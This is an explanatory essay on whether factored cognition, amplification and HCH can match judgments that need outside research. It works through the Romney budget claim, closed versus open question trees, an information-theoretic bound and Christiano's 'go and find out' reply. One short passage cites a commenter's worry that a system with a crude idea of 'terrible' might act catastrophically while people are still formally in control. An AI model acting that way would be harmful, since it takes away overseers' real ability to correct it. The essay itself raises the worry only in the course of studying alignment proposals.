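# Whether factored cognition and amplification can reproduce judgments that depend on outside research

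## What researched judgments are and how question-splitting schemes work

Factored cognition means solving a hard question by splitting it into small ones and giving each to someone who sees only that part. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, several proposals use this idea to define a good answer as the one a person would give if they could consult a great many copies of themselves, each working on one small subquestion. Such a group might handle questions too large for any single person to answer or check. But a careful person also looks things up, runs tests and asks people who know, and it is not obvious that any number of subquestions can replace that research.

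Ought, a non-profit that studied how machine learning could support careful thinking, opens its project page *Predicting Slow Judgments* with a claim Mitt Romney made in May 2012, while running for president. Romney said that as governor of Massachusetts he had not just slowed the growth of the state's government but "actually cut it". Anyone can guess true or false in a few seconds, but to check the claim, Jacobson (2012), in *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*, obtained the state's spending totals from an independent taxpayers' foundation. Spending rose about 24 percent, from $22.47 billion in fiscal 2002, the last budget before Romney had any influence, to $27.92 billion in fiscal 2007, the last one he helped shape. After adjustment for inflation, it fell about 0.3 percent, so Jacobson also had to decide which measure the claim was about. Romney had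 added no qualification, which pointed to raw dollars, and the foundation's research director agreed, so Jacobson rated the claim False.

The guess is a *fast judgment*, the answer a person gives within seconds and before any research. A *researched judgment* is the answer the same person would give after an extended period of thinking and gathering outside information. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) draws nearly the same line. It defines a fast judgment as one that takes roughly 30 seconds or less and comes easily to most people. Slow judgments may involve long stretches of "deliberate reasoning, research, experimentation, and discussion with other people". The distinction depends on the time taken and the use of outside information, regardless of what goes on in the person's head.

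That definition of "slow" is a little wider than "researched". An hour spent on a sum produces a slow judgment just as an hour in an archive does, and participants in one of the team's two tasks were not allowed to look anything up. The *information gap* is the part of the difference between a fast and a researched judgment that comes from evidence the fast judge lacked. The *reasoning gap* is the part that more thinking about the same evidence would remove. Lacking the Massachusetts budget figures contributes to the information gap. Failing to see that an unqualified "cut" most naturally means raw dollars contributes to the reasoning gap, since a reader could work that out from the sentence alone.

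AI developers would like models that predict slow judgments because much valuable work consists of them, such as a doctor's advice after a thorough examination or a researcher's opinion of a paper after a careful reading. The obstacle is the time needed to collect training data. Evans and colleagues imagine a video lecture whose errors take five hours of fact-checking to find. Collecting a million labels at that rate would take 2,500 people a year. Video and social media sites collect fast judgments by the million as clicks and likes, but a system that learns only from these will recommend lectures that look good at first glance. One proposal is therefore to collect a few slow labels and many fast ones, so that a model can learn when a fast judgment is a good substitute for a slow one.

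Careful labels still take a lot of time to produce. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that evaluators needed just under a minute on average to give a verdict on an item, and about five times as long to talk through their reasons afterwards. Six graduate students and three senior reviewers spent roughly 800 hours on the reference verdicts for *OSReward* (2026), a single test set about AI agents that operate computers.

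Question-splitting also has a safety motive. An AI system that decides at each step as a person would might stay close to what people want, but Evans and colleagues think this is promising only if the system imitates people's deliberate judgments. That requires many deliberate judgments, including on questions too big for one person, and question-splitting is a proposed way to produce them.

### Splitting a question

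Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of multiplying 351 by 5019. Suppose each worker can do only very easy arithmetic. The first worker splits the problem into 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and sends each to a different worker. The worker with 300 × 5019 asks another worker for 3 × 5019, gets back 15,057, adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The other two return 250,950 and 5,019. The first worker, who is the only one to have seen the number 351, adds the three results and answers 1,761,669.

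Each participant is a *node* with one question and some time to work on it, and the nodes form a tree by asking each other subquestions. In Stuhlmüller's talk *Factored Cognition* (2018), a node can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask a subquestion. Nodes exchange only questions and answers, so the whole process is recorded and a machine-learning system can learn from it. They share large objects by passing pointers to them. For example, a node can ask why a character in a novel crashed the car and attach a pointer to the book, and the nodes below it open only the pages they need.

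Arithmetic is about the easiest case for question-splitting. Stuhlmüller listed checking politicians' statements among the problems likely to be hard for the method, because people weigh such evidence using hunches they find hard to put into words. This concern is about combining evidence that is already available, not about obtaining it.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* page describes the same idea on a larger scale. In its thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but reply instantly. If the person uses all 100 copies, about 25 hours of work goes into one answer. If each copy can also use 100 copies, the total exceeds 2,500 hours.

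Developers now routinely use the technique with language models in place of people. A prompt printed in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) has a model write one to five subquestions for "colleagues" who do not know the main question, so each subquestion must include its own background. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a method for training agents whose helpers are other instances of the same model. The agents' work includes research questions that involve several rounds of retrieval.

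### Amplification, distillation and HCH

*Amplification* makes a stronger question-answerer by letting a person consult a weaker one many times. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) illustrates it with a system A that knows how much table salt and table sugar dissolve in water but cannot combine the two facts to say which dissolves better. The person asks A how one measures solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

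The trouble is the cost. With 100 helpers per node, every extra level multiplies the work by about 100. *Distillation* is the remedy: train a fast model to give the answers that the slow, amplified process would give. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out the combined procedure. They write Amplify^H(X) for a person H working with several copies of a model X, and it runs as follows:

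1. H receives a question Q and picks a useful subquestion Q₁.
2. X supplies the subanswer A₁ = X(Q₁), and H picks the next subquestion in the light of it.
3. After k rounds H writes a final answer A.
4. X trains on many such pairs (Q, A), until it can give in one step something close to what the group needed many steps to reach.
5. H starts again with copies of the improved X.

At first X answers at random and doesn't help H, so it learns only what H can answer alone. Then it learns to answer questions that need one split, and then questions whose parts also need splitting. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the loop as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a human answering questions with access to M. Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares the process to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program in which a slow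 search improves on a network's first choice of move and the network then learns to predict what the search would pick. Unlike Go, which has a winner, question-splitting has no outside score, and the only standard is how H chooses to split questions and combine answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in the role of H. In one task, X gets a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another place in the list, and has to say where item x ends up after many applications of σ. The program repeatedly halves the number of applications using σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one further application when the number is odd, until it reaches "What is σ(x)?". The team calls such bottom-level questions primitive questions, and their answers come directly from the permutation rather than from X. The procedure therefore needed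 facts at the bottom of the tree, and it worked in these tests because every relevant fact came with the question.

If the tree grows without limit, the result is *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, Christiano (2018) imagines Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. One commenter pointed out that if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work. The process can finish if he instead answers what he can and splits the rest into simpler parts.

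### Considered judgment as a fixed point

Christiano had earlier defined a close relative of HCH, called "considered judgment", that is more explicit about what the person may do. A person receives a question Q as a file on a computer and has a few days to write an answer. The computer also runs a function J, which immediately returns an answer to any other question. The person can use J but not look inside it.

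Let R[J] be the function that takes each question to the answer this person would end up writing with J available. The person can call J as often as they like, so R[J] should be at least as good as J, and we can think of R as a way to improve functions. If J = R[J], a few more days of work with J's help would change none of the answers. Such a J is called a fixed point of R, and Christiano proposes calling it the person's considered judgment. When the person calls this J, they are consulting their own considered answers to other questions.

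In chess, for example, this can produce knowledge the person lacks. To decide whether White wins from a given position, the person lists White's legal moves and asks J whether White wins after each one, with Black to play. If the position is checkmate, the person can answer without calling J. Correct answers at the end of the game ensure correct answers one move earlier, and so on back to the opening, provided the person handles repeated positions carefully.

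If J may give random answers, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one suitable J exists, but not that there is only one. For a person who just forwards Q to J, the condition reduces to J(Q) = J(Q), which any answer satisfies, including a terrible one. A commenter raised the same problem about HCH, and Christiano accepted that unless every chain of subquestions ends, the definition allows a whole class of solutions, and ruling out the bad ones takes further work.

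The list of tools matters most for Romney's claim. Christiano lets the person reason and write programs, but also run experiments and talk to other people, such as a friend, before writing the answer. A call to J can therefore return information that the person had to get from the outside world.

Christiano also holds the person and their environment fixed across all calls. The same days unfold again each time, with only the question and the function J changed. This matters because official figures can change. Koff (2010), in *Portman uses new and improved job-loss number to criticize stimulus*, reports that the official count of jobs Ohio had lost since the federal stimulus was 127,900 in June 2010. By October, statisticians had revised the count for the same period to 130,000. Two nodes that looked up the figure four months apart would disagree even if neither had made a mistake. A fixed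 environment removes that problem. Read literally, it also allows something no real group of researchers could do: one call could use up the last of a blood sample on one test, and another call could use up the same sample on a different test.

### Closed and open trees

In a *closed tree*, nodes can use only the question, what they already know and one another's answers. In an *open tree*, some nodes can also get new information from the world. An *external call* is any step that brings in such information, such as a search, a document request, a measurement or an interview. Material attached to the question counts as part of the question, so a tree whose nodes read a long attached report through pointers is still closed. It becomes open if a node can request a different report.

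The schemes described so far differ on this point, and Christiano's own work falls on both sides.

| Scheme | What a node can draw on | Kind of tree |
|---|---|---|
| Considered judgment | Reasoning, programming, experiments, conversation, calls to J | Open |
| *Capability amplification* | The weaker system and "any other tools at our disposal" | Open, if the tools reach outside |
| HCH | Copies of Hugh; no mention of outside tools | Unspecified |
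| Ought's 15-minute thought experiment | A computer for looking up facts, and 100 copies | Open |
| Ought's basic recursive scheme | The question, attached data and subanswers | Closed |
| Christiano and colleagues' experiments | The supplied context and copies of X | Closed |
| *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* | Retrieved evidence and copies of the same model | Open |

Late in its taxonomy, Ought notes that the schemes described up to that point had "no way to query for more information", and it then considers giving nodes access to Google and Wikipedia. In other work, it is easy to miss that a subquestion needs outside research. Christiano and colleagues show how a realistic problem might split using the choice between two designs for a city's transit system, and their subquestions include evaluating current usage and searching for comparable projects. In a closed tree, where nodes can't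 look anything up, they could answer these only from what they remember.

The same goes for Massachusetts. Nodes in a closed tree can discuss what Romney meant by "cut". They can also ask what the state spent in 2002 and 2007, but unless some node already knows, they will get no answer or a guess. In an open tree, a node can ask the taxpayers' foundation for the figures. Which kind of tree do the alignment proposals need to match a researched judgment, and how much of that judgment can each kind reproduce?

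## Why splitting a question adds no evidence about the world

A closed tree can't supply a budget figure that its nodes neither know nor can work out. This is obvious, but it's easy to forget when a tree has a million nodes, and people often misjudge which facts they could work out. It matters a lot whether an answer is missing for lack of information or for lack of reasoning, and in some cases it's hard to tell which.

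### Placing an answer in one gap or the other

Suppose a person has stored knowledge K and receives a question Q about whether some claim is true. A perfect reasoner with only K and Q would give the claim a probability p. The person's fast judgment gives it a different probability, r. More thought can move r towards p, and the error this removes is the reasoning gap. Improving on p takes new evidence, and the further error this evidence removes is the information gap.

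Someone may have read the Massachusetts totals years ago but be unable to recall them. The evidence is still in K, so this is a reasoning gap, and a tree has a reasonable way to close it. People often recognise what they can't recall, so one node can list candidate figures and ask other nodes whether each looks familiar. But no node can use a memory that no question would bring back, so K should mean what the nodes can retrieve in the time they have, which may be much less than their brains contain.

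Reasoning can close part of the gap by producing an estimate. A person who remembers the state's population and roughly what a state spends on each resident can multiply the two to get a total. But this estimate could easily be 20 percent out. Jacobson found an inflation-adjusted change of only about 0.3 percent, so the estimate could not settle whether spending rose or fell. The remaining error is part of the information gap.

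Long computations are harder to classify. If a program would take a thousand years to run, its output still follows from the program, so no observation is missing. In setting out considered judgment, Christiano nevertheless treated a sufficiently complex computation as another kind of empirical fact, like the exact weight of Mars, because a person with a few days may be unable to learn either. The two differ if the tree has no size limit. One node can advance the program by a single step and ask another node for the result of the rest, so enough nodes will eventually finish the computation, but no number of nodes can measure the weight of Mars. (Christiano accepts the point about Mars, and adds that the process could still answer by recommending an experiment.) Under the definition, the computation therefore belongs to the reasoning gap, although a tree of a few thousand nodes can't obtain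 its output any more than it can take a measurement.

A fact belongs to the information gap if it doesn't follow from K and Q, even if a clerk could find it in a book in minutes. If nobody in the tree has read the book, the nodes are no better placed than if it had never been written. The entries in a table of logarithms are outside the gap, because the nodes could work them out for themselves.

### The argument

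Let X be a fact about the outside world, such as the 2007 total, and let A be the final answer that comes out of a closed tree. The argument that splitting adds no evidence about X goes like this:

1. Whatever a node writes, whether an answer or a subquestion, depends only on the messages it has received, its stored knowledge K, and chance, such as which of two ideas occurs to it first.
2. No node observes anything new. Messages come only from other nodes, except for the original question Q.
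3. Given K and Q, chance carries no information about X. Whatever makes one idea occur before another has nothing to do with what Massachusetts spent.
4. It follows that A depends only on K, Q and chance. To see this, take each message that went into A, replace it with the things it depended on, and keep going until no messages are left.

Information theory then gives a limit:

I(X; A) ≤ I(X; K, Q)

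The mutual information I(X; A) measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about X. It equals H(X) − H(X | A), where H(X) is the entropy of X, the average of log 1/P(x) over its possible values, and H(X | A) is the entropy that remains once A is known. With base-2 logarithms, a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has zero. The answer A can't contain more information about an outside fact X than the question and the nodes' existing knowledge already did.

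R stands for all the chance events. Since A depends only on K, Q and R, I(X; A) is at most I(X; K, Q, R), which equals I(X; K, Q) + I(X; R | K, Q). The third premise makes the last term zero, so I(X; A) is at most I(X; K, Q). This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. The bound doesn't depend on the number of nodes, the depth of the tree, the hours worked or how skillfully anyone splits the question.

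*Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (Buscemi, 2016) builds on an analogy between data-processing inequalities and the second law of thermodynamics. The analogy applies to "computationally isolated" systems, which evolve without an external memory. Buscemi proves that the inequalities hold if and only if the system is isolated. Only a closed tree is isolated in this sense.

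Repeating amplification doesn't remove this limit. An appendix to *Capability amplification* starts from ∅, a policy that always outputs nothing, and writes H for a human together with every tool other than the system being amplified. One round gives ∅⁺, a simple computation that calls on H. The next gives ∅⁺⁺, which calls on both H and ∅⁺. Because ∅⁺ itself reduces to calls on H, so does ∅⁺⁺, and the same holds after a thousand rounds. A system built this way therefore can't reach the outside world if H can't. Christiano lets H use any tools, so cutting the tree off from the outside world is a restriction added to his definition.

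In HCH the nodes are copies of one person and share one K. In a team of real people, each member has their own K, and the limit depends on all of them together. Recruiting someone who once worked in the state's budget office adds evidence about Massachusetts, much as a trip to the archive would, while adding another copy of Hugh does not. A team may therefore succeed at splitting questions partly because its members know different things, an advantage HCH would lack. A model trained on a large amount of text starts with a much larger K than any one person, but the same inequality applies.

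Even a very large tree can't get round the limit by trying every possibility. Nodes can easily list every total from $20 billion to $30 billion in steps of $10 million. One of the 1,001 entries, $27.92 billion, is correct, but no node has anything to check the entries against. Trying everything works in chess because the nodes can check each line of play against the rules.

### What one source is worth

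Suppose everything the nodes know supports a claim at 0.6. Score a reported probability r by its squared error: (1 − r)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false. The expected error is

0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r² = 0.24 + (r − 0.6)²

The second term is zero when r is 0.6. The 0.24 doesn't depend on what the nodes report, so no closed tree can get below 0.24 on average.

Now suppose one node can consult a source that is right 90 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The source will support the claim with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, in which case the claim's probability rises to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.931. Otherwise the source contradicts the claim, and the probability falls to 0.06/0.42, or about 0.143. The expected error is now 0.58 × 0.931 × 0.069 + 0.42 × 0.143 × 0.857, or about 0.089.

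| How the judge reaches an answer | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Guesses 0.9 at once | 0.33 |
| Reasons perfectly from K and Q, and reports 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Consults the source and simply believes it | 0.10 |
| Consults the source and weighs it against K and Q | 0.089 |
| Does the same with two independent sources | 0.053 |

For the judge who guesses 0.9, the reasoning gap is 0.09 and the information gap for a single source is about 0.15. Even a judge who accepts what the source says without considering K further does far better than a perfect reasoner without a source.

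The proportions are different if K already supports the claim at 0.98. Perfect reasoning then brings the error down to 0.0196, and the same source lowers it only to about 0.017. A fast judge who had guessed 0.6 would get nearly all of the improvement from thinking. How much of a researched judgment a closed tree can reproduce therefore varies from question to question, depending on how much K already settles.

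The familiar result that a majority vote can be far more accurate than a single voter does not contradict the floor of 0.24, because it assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. If each of 101 independent voters is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But copies of one person lean the same way for the same reasons, and if the evidence in K is misleading, it will mislead them all. A vote among them only shows which answer the evidence in K favors, and one careful copy could have reported that alone.

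### Salt, sugar and where the facts come from

Christiano's example of salt and sugar shows the same dependence on stored facts. The two solubilities, 360 grams and 2 kilograms, came from somebody who had dissolved salt and sugar in water and weighed them. Two leaves of the tree, the nodes at the bottom with no further subquestions, already contained these results. Splitting the question contributed the idea of comparing them and the step of dividing one by the other. In a sense this produced new knowledge, because nobody had compared the two figures before.

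When a leaf lacks a fact, splitting its question further helps only if the nodes know the answers to the smaller questions. If A, the weaker system, had known the figure for salt but not for sugar, the person could have asked about the structure of a sugar molecule, or how strongly it attracts water. The answers might well have suggested that sugar dissolves easily, but they too would have had to come from something A knew. To get from them to 2 kilograms, the nodes would have needed either a very good theory of solutions and a great deal of computation, or a remembered measurement of something similar.

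Christiano gives the person twenty seconds in this example but suggests that the real limit might be eight hours. With eight hours, a kitchen scale and a bag of sugar, the person could skip the subquestions and measure, which would be an external call.

### A function locked in one brain

So far, any node has been able to consult K. Another appendix to *Capability amplification* gives an example in which every participant carries the missing information, but no tree can use it. Christiano uses the example to illustrate an *obstruction*. An obstruction divides all the policies a system might follow into a lower and a higher group, where no amount of amplification makes a policy in the lower group as good as one in the higher group.

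Suppose Christiano's brain encodes a random function f, which takes any string of 0s and 1s and returns a 0 or a 1. The only way to evaluate f is to read him a string at one bit per second and hear his answer. If the amplification procedure takes N seconds, the lower group consists of every policy that someone could carry out with an *oracle* for f that accepts strings of up to N bits. An oracle is a theoretical device that answers one fixed kind of query correctly and whose workings nobody can inspect.

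Amplification can't lead out of this group, for two reasons:

- The limited oracle is enough to simulate everything that happens during the procedure. It covers any calls to a policy in the group, and it covers Christiano's own part, since nobody can read him more than N bits in N seconds. Amplifying a policy in the group therefore gives another policy in the group.
- The limited oracle doesn't help with even one string of N + 1 bits. Because f is random, its values for shorter strings carry no information about its values for longer ones.

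Christiano suggests a time limit of one day, which is 86,400 seconds. Every copy of him then has the value of f for a string of 86,401 bits in his head, but no tree of such copies can find it. Two copies can't share the work by each listening to half the string, because the value depends on one brain having heard all of it. A less artificial case would be an editor who can judge a novel only after reading it from beginning to end, in a tree where each node has only fifteen minutes.

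Whether this matters depends on what the function contains, and Christiano considers three possibilities. If the function contains only random bits, it doesn't matter, because any other random bits would work just as well.

The function might instead hold important information about a person's values. Christiano grants that even a very clever system might not learn what someone values from a day's contact, since that could take long reflection or a study of the person's brain. He thinks a system could manage for a while knowing only that people don't want anything terrible to happen, that they want to stay in control of the systems they build, and that they don't want those systems to fall behind competitors. Until it learned the rest, it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things, which Christiano calls "not a catastrophic problem". One commenter disagreed, arguing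 that a system with a crude idea of "terrible" might do something catastrophic while people were still formally in control, because computers think so much faster than people.

The worst case is that f holds information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A policy without that information may lose out to one that has it. Most of what people look up for a researched judgment seems to be of this kind. Facts such as a patient's test results or a state's accounts determine whether the judgment is right. They are not interchangeable with other bits, and they are not facts about anybody's values that can wait until later.

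The same appendices describe a related problem about time rather than evidence. A tree has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, but each copy of H lasts one day and has never encountered calculus. Perhaps H couldn't come to understand the theory within a day, whatever it was shown. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, and copies that don't understand the theory would have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano thinks this sounds hard. If it can't be done, closed trees will leave some reasoning gaps as well as evidence gaps.

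### How much a tree can gain without new evidence

The data-processing inequality limits what even a perfect reasoner can learn from K and Q, but people fall far short of that limit. Someone who has extracted only a hundredth of the available information can still extract much more. This is the main reason to expect a good deal from closed trees despite the argument, and a mathematical theory supports it.

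Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a pile of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's information theory, the standard one, the coded messages tell you as much about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode them. Any real reader learns far more from the decoded text. So Xu and colleagues measure information relative to V, the set of prediction methods that a given observer is able to use. They write H_V(Y | X) for the uncertainty about Y that remains when the observer sees X and uses the best method in V, and define usable information as

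I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where ∅ means that the observer sees nothing. If X is the coded text, Y the thing to predict and t the decoding step, then I_V(t(X) → Y) is greater than I_V(X → Y), which is close to zero. Computation has created usable information. If V contains every possible method, the formula reduces to Shannon's and computation creates nothing.

A tree can be described as a way of enlarging V, since a person with a hundred copies has a larger set of methods than the same person with only fifteen minutes. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging V never increases the remaining uncertainty, which can fall no lower than Shannon's H(Y | X), the limit given earlier. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on physics research, also distinguishes what is theoretically present in data from what an observer with limited computing power can extract, and treats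 the difference as fundamental for such an observer. A footnote in *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) describes an eminent physicist who demanded to know how anyone could speak of information increasing in computation when Shannon's theory rules it out. The reply given there is that the increase is relative to the observer, and that much of the use of computation lies in discarding irrelevant information and keeping what is wanted.

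The gains can be large. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess without learning from human games. It started with only the rules and a learning procedure, both short to write down, and ended up with megabytes of learned structure. Mathematicians likewise derive new results from axioms without outside information.

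Finzi and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how unevenly more computation helps. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change in steps according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The first row fully determines the last, so no information is missing. The models soon predicted perfectly under one rule, kept improving with more computation under a second, and made no progress under a third. A question that more thinking could answer in principle may in practice be answered quickly, slowly or not at all, and it is hard to tell which from the form of the question.

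A recent case from cryptography shows how badly even experts can misjudge this. In 2000 the US standards body NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now protect much of the web's traffic. Each came with a "seed", a long number that helps define the curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and some people suspected a back door. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available account was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke phrase along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He could not recall the details, and he died in 2023.

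Only information seemed to be missing, and people tried to find it. The researcher Steve Weis filed a public-records request, and NIST replied that it had no relevant documents, according to the correspondence in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty in 2023, and his announcement describes the seeds as arbitrary numbers that Solinas generated in 1997.

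Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then found the answer in under half an hour. Claude set the joke phrase aside, guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and tested 34 combinations against the published seeds. In several seeds the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, as it would be in the output of a standard generator called lrand48. The odds of that happening by chance were 1 in 5,810. Claude then ran the generator backwards to its starting point and found that somebody had started it from the computer's clock. All ten recovered times fell between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed of the most widely used curve was candidate number 1,842 in a run on 16 August 1997.

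The evidence had been public for a quarter of a century. A starting time and a count of candidates determine all 160 bits of a seed, and anyone who knew the generators of the period could in principle have found both. Doing so required the right guess and some mathematics. If the NSA had used a strong modern generator, the same information would have been there, but no feasible amount of thinking would have extracted it. Infobae also reports what remains unexplained, including the seed of one further curve and the origin of several "base points", another ingredient of the standard. More thought may explain these too, or the evidence may be gone.

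In all these examples, the answer was implicit in the material at hand. For researched judgments, it matters how often this is true of ordinary facts about the world, and people have long disagreed about that.

### How far inference can stretch

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, uses a story to argue that much can be inferred from little data. The stars begin to flicker, one bit per second, and after about a month and a half humanity has received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture of another universe. With ten years to study each picture, scientists work out much of that universe's physics and eventually its inhabitants' psychology. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He suggests that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third video frame of a falling apple.

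Yudkowsky accepts that one additional bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it. He argues that this limit is far above anything people achieve. A story can't show how far above, but the seeds suggest that he is right about some cases. Even in the story, the scientists keep needing data. Two theories survive years of debate after the first picture. The second picture rules out one of them within 128 bits, and the third forces a major revision of the other.

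A computational physicist who writes as titotal answered the claim about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A video shows them falling side by side without moving towards each other. For a viewer who has never heard of the Earth, this counts against the idea that masses attract. To measure the attraction, Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a specially built balance, and a cage to keep out the wind. Later frames of the video add little, because by the twentieth the viewer already knows how the apple accelerates.

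titotal had also played a trick. The pictures of an apple and of grass that accompany the essay came from computer animations whose programs contain neither Newton's nor Einstein's gravity. Anyone who confidently derived relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky claims that the theory would be on the list of hypotheses, perhaps not at the top, while titotal takes him to mean that it would receive a fairly high probability. The weaker claim may well be true, but it is of little use for judging facts. The right total is also on the list of 1,001 budget totals, but that doesn't help anyone identify it. A researcher needs a reason to pick one entry over the others, and titotal has the stronger argument on that point. Finding that reason requires the right kind of observations, which more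 thinking can't supply.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue from chaos theory. In a chaotic system small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the uncertainty starts at δ and grows by a factor of e^(λt) over a time t, it reaches the largest tolerable size Δ after

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The length of a reliable forecast therefore grows only logarithmically with the precision of the measurements. If the uncertainty doubles every two days, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by about twenty days, and one a million times more precise extends it by about forty. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Intelligence can't remove the uncertainty, which comes from measurements and ultimately from quantum physics. In simpler chaotic systems, a forecaster can still describe the range and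 frequency of outcomes, though not what will happen on a given day. In others, even those statistics drift unpredictably.

The argument is sound for systems known to be chaotic, but Heninger and Johnson say it is harder to apply to messier ones, such as a whole human brain. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a reader objected that limits on prediction don't show that human ability is near the limit. One could ask a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on impossible predictions.

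Chaos limits researchers as well as closed trees. Nobody can look up the weather for a day two months from now, so a researched judgment about it will be poor too, and an open tree has little advantage. The advantage appears once the day has passed and the weather can be looked up. Massachusetts's spending in 2007 depended on court cases, storms, recessions and votes in the legislature. No one could have inferred the figure of $27.92 billion from what people knew in 2002, however long they thought, but by 2012 the taxpayers' foundation had it on file.

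## The reply that the answer can be an instruction to go and find out

A tree that lacks the Massachusetts totals is still good enough for someone who needs them if its answer is to ask the taxpayers' foundation. Christiano has given this reply to the worry about missing facts twice. He first gave it in his essay on considered judgment, about a machine that has to decide what to do, and in 2018 he gave a broader version that covers amplification as a whole.

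### Weighing Mars

Christiano's function J returns a person's considered judgment on any question. He wanted a machine to compute J("What should the machine do?") and then act on the answer. He accepted that considered judgment will get a question like "Exactly how much does Mars weigh?" wrong unless the person already knows enough to work out the answer, or can collect the information in the few days allowed. But the question put to J is what the machine should do, and the right answer may be to run an experiment.

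One could instead define considered judgment to include the results of every possible experiment. Christiano thought this would gain nothing, because the machine doesn't have those results and would still need to run an experiment before it could act on its result.

Suppose the machine has to put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars. The nodes of its tree know the law of gravity but no figures about Mars. The process could then go like this:

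1. The machine asks the tree what to do.
2. The nodes work out that the braking burn depends on the planet's mass, which none of them knows. One node points out that a moon's orbit reveals the mass of its planet. The tree returns a research plan: find a moon of Mars, then measure its distance from the planet's centre and the time it takes to go round.
3. The machine carries out the plan. Phobos, the larger of the two moons, orbits about 9,376 kilometres from the centre of Mars and takes about 7 hours and 39 minutes.
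4. The machine adds both measurements to the question and asks again.
5. The nodes calculate M = 4π²a³/(GT²), where a is the distance, T the time and G the gravitational constant. The result is about 6.4 × 10²³ kilograms. The tree now returns instructions for the burn, or a plan for better measurements if this figure is too rough.

The tree is closed each time the machine runs it, since no node observes anything, and the limit on what a closed tree can tell us still applies. But the question gets longer. After t rounds with results e₁ to eₜ, the limit is

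I(X; A) ≤ I(X; K, Q, e₁, …, eₜ)

and every informative result raises it. The machine and the tree together therefore form an open system, although all the external calls happen between runs. (Letting nodes make such calls themselves is a different design.) Today's AI agents work in much the same way: a model chooses a search, a program runs it, and the results join the text that the model reads next.

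Christiano's own sketch of the machine allows for new results. An algorithm reads a log of earlier questions and answers and predicts what the person would write next. The machine uses this prediction for 99 percent of questions. For the other 1 percent, the person does the work and the answer goes into the log. Christiano suggested also logging sensor readings so that the algorithm would keep up with changes in the world.

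### A policy for handling data

The 2018 version of this reply came up in an argument about a different question. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) asks how a large group of people, each working for one day, could come to understand something that none of them understands individually. In his test case, each person knows arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky couldn't see how they would invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method for training neural networks, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a larger AI program.

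A commenter raised a similar doubt. HCH would have to accumulate knowledge and build discoveries on it, and the commenter didn't see how it could do so without its people becoming "human transistors". The commenter found it plausible that large teams could reproduce any human discovery if each scientist worked for a week, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week.

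Christiano asked in reply which abilities a group might be unable to reproduce. One kind is a learned skill that a person can use only by running their own brain on the problem, as with the random function locked in his head. He agreed that if the skill rests on facts about the outside world, amplification can't recover it without interacting with the world. He did not consider this a failure, because nobody had expected amplification to produce empirical knowledge by itself. Amplification was meant to produce "a good policy for handling empirical data as empirical data comes in".

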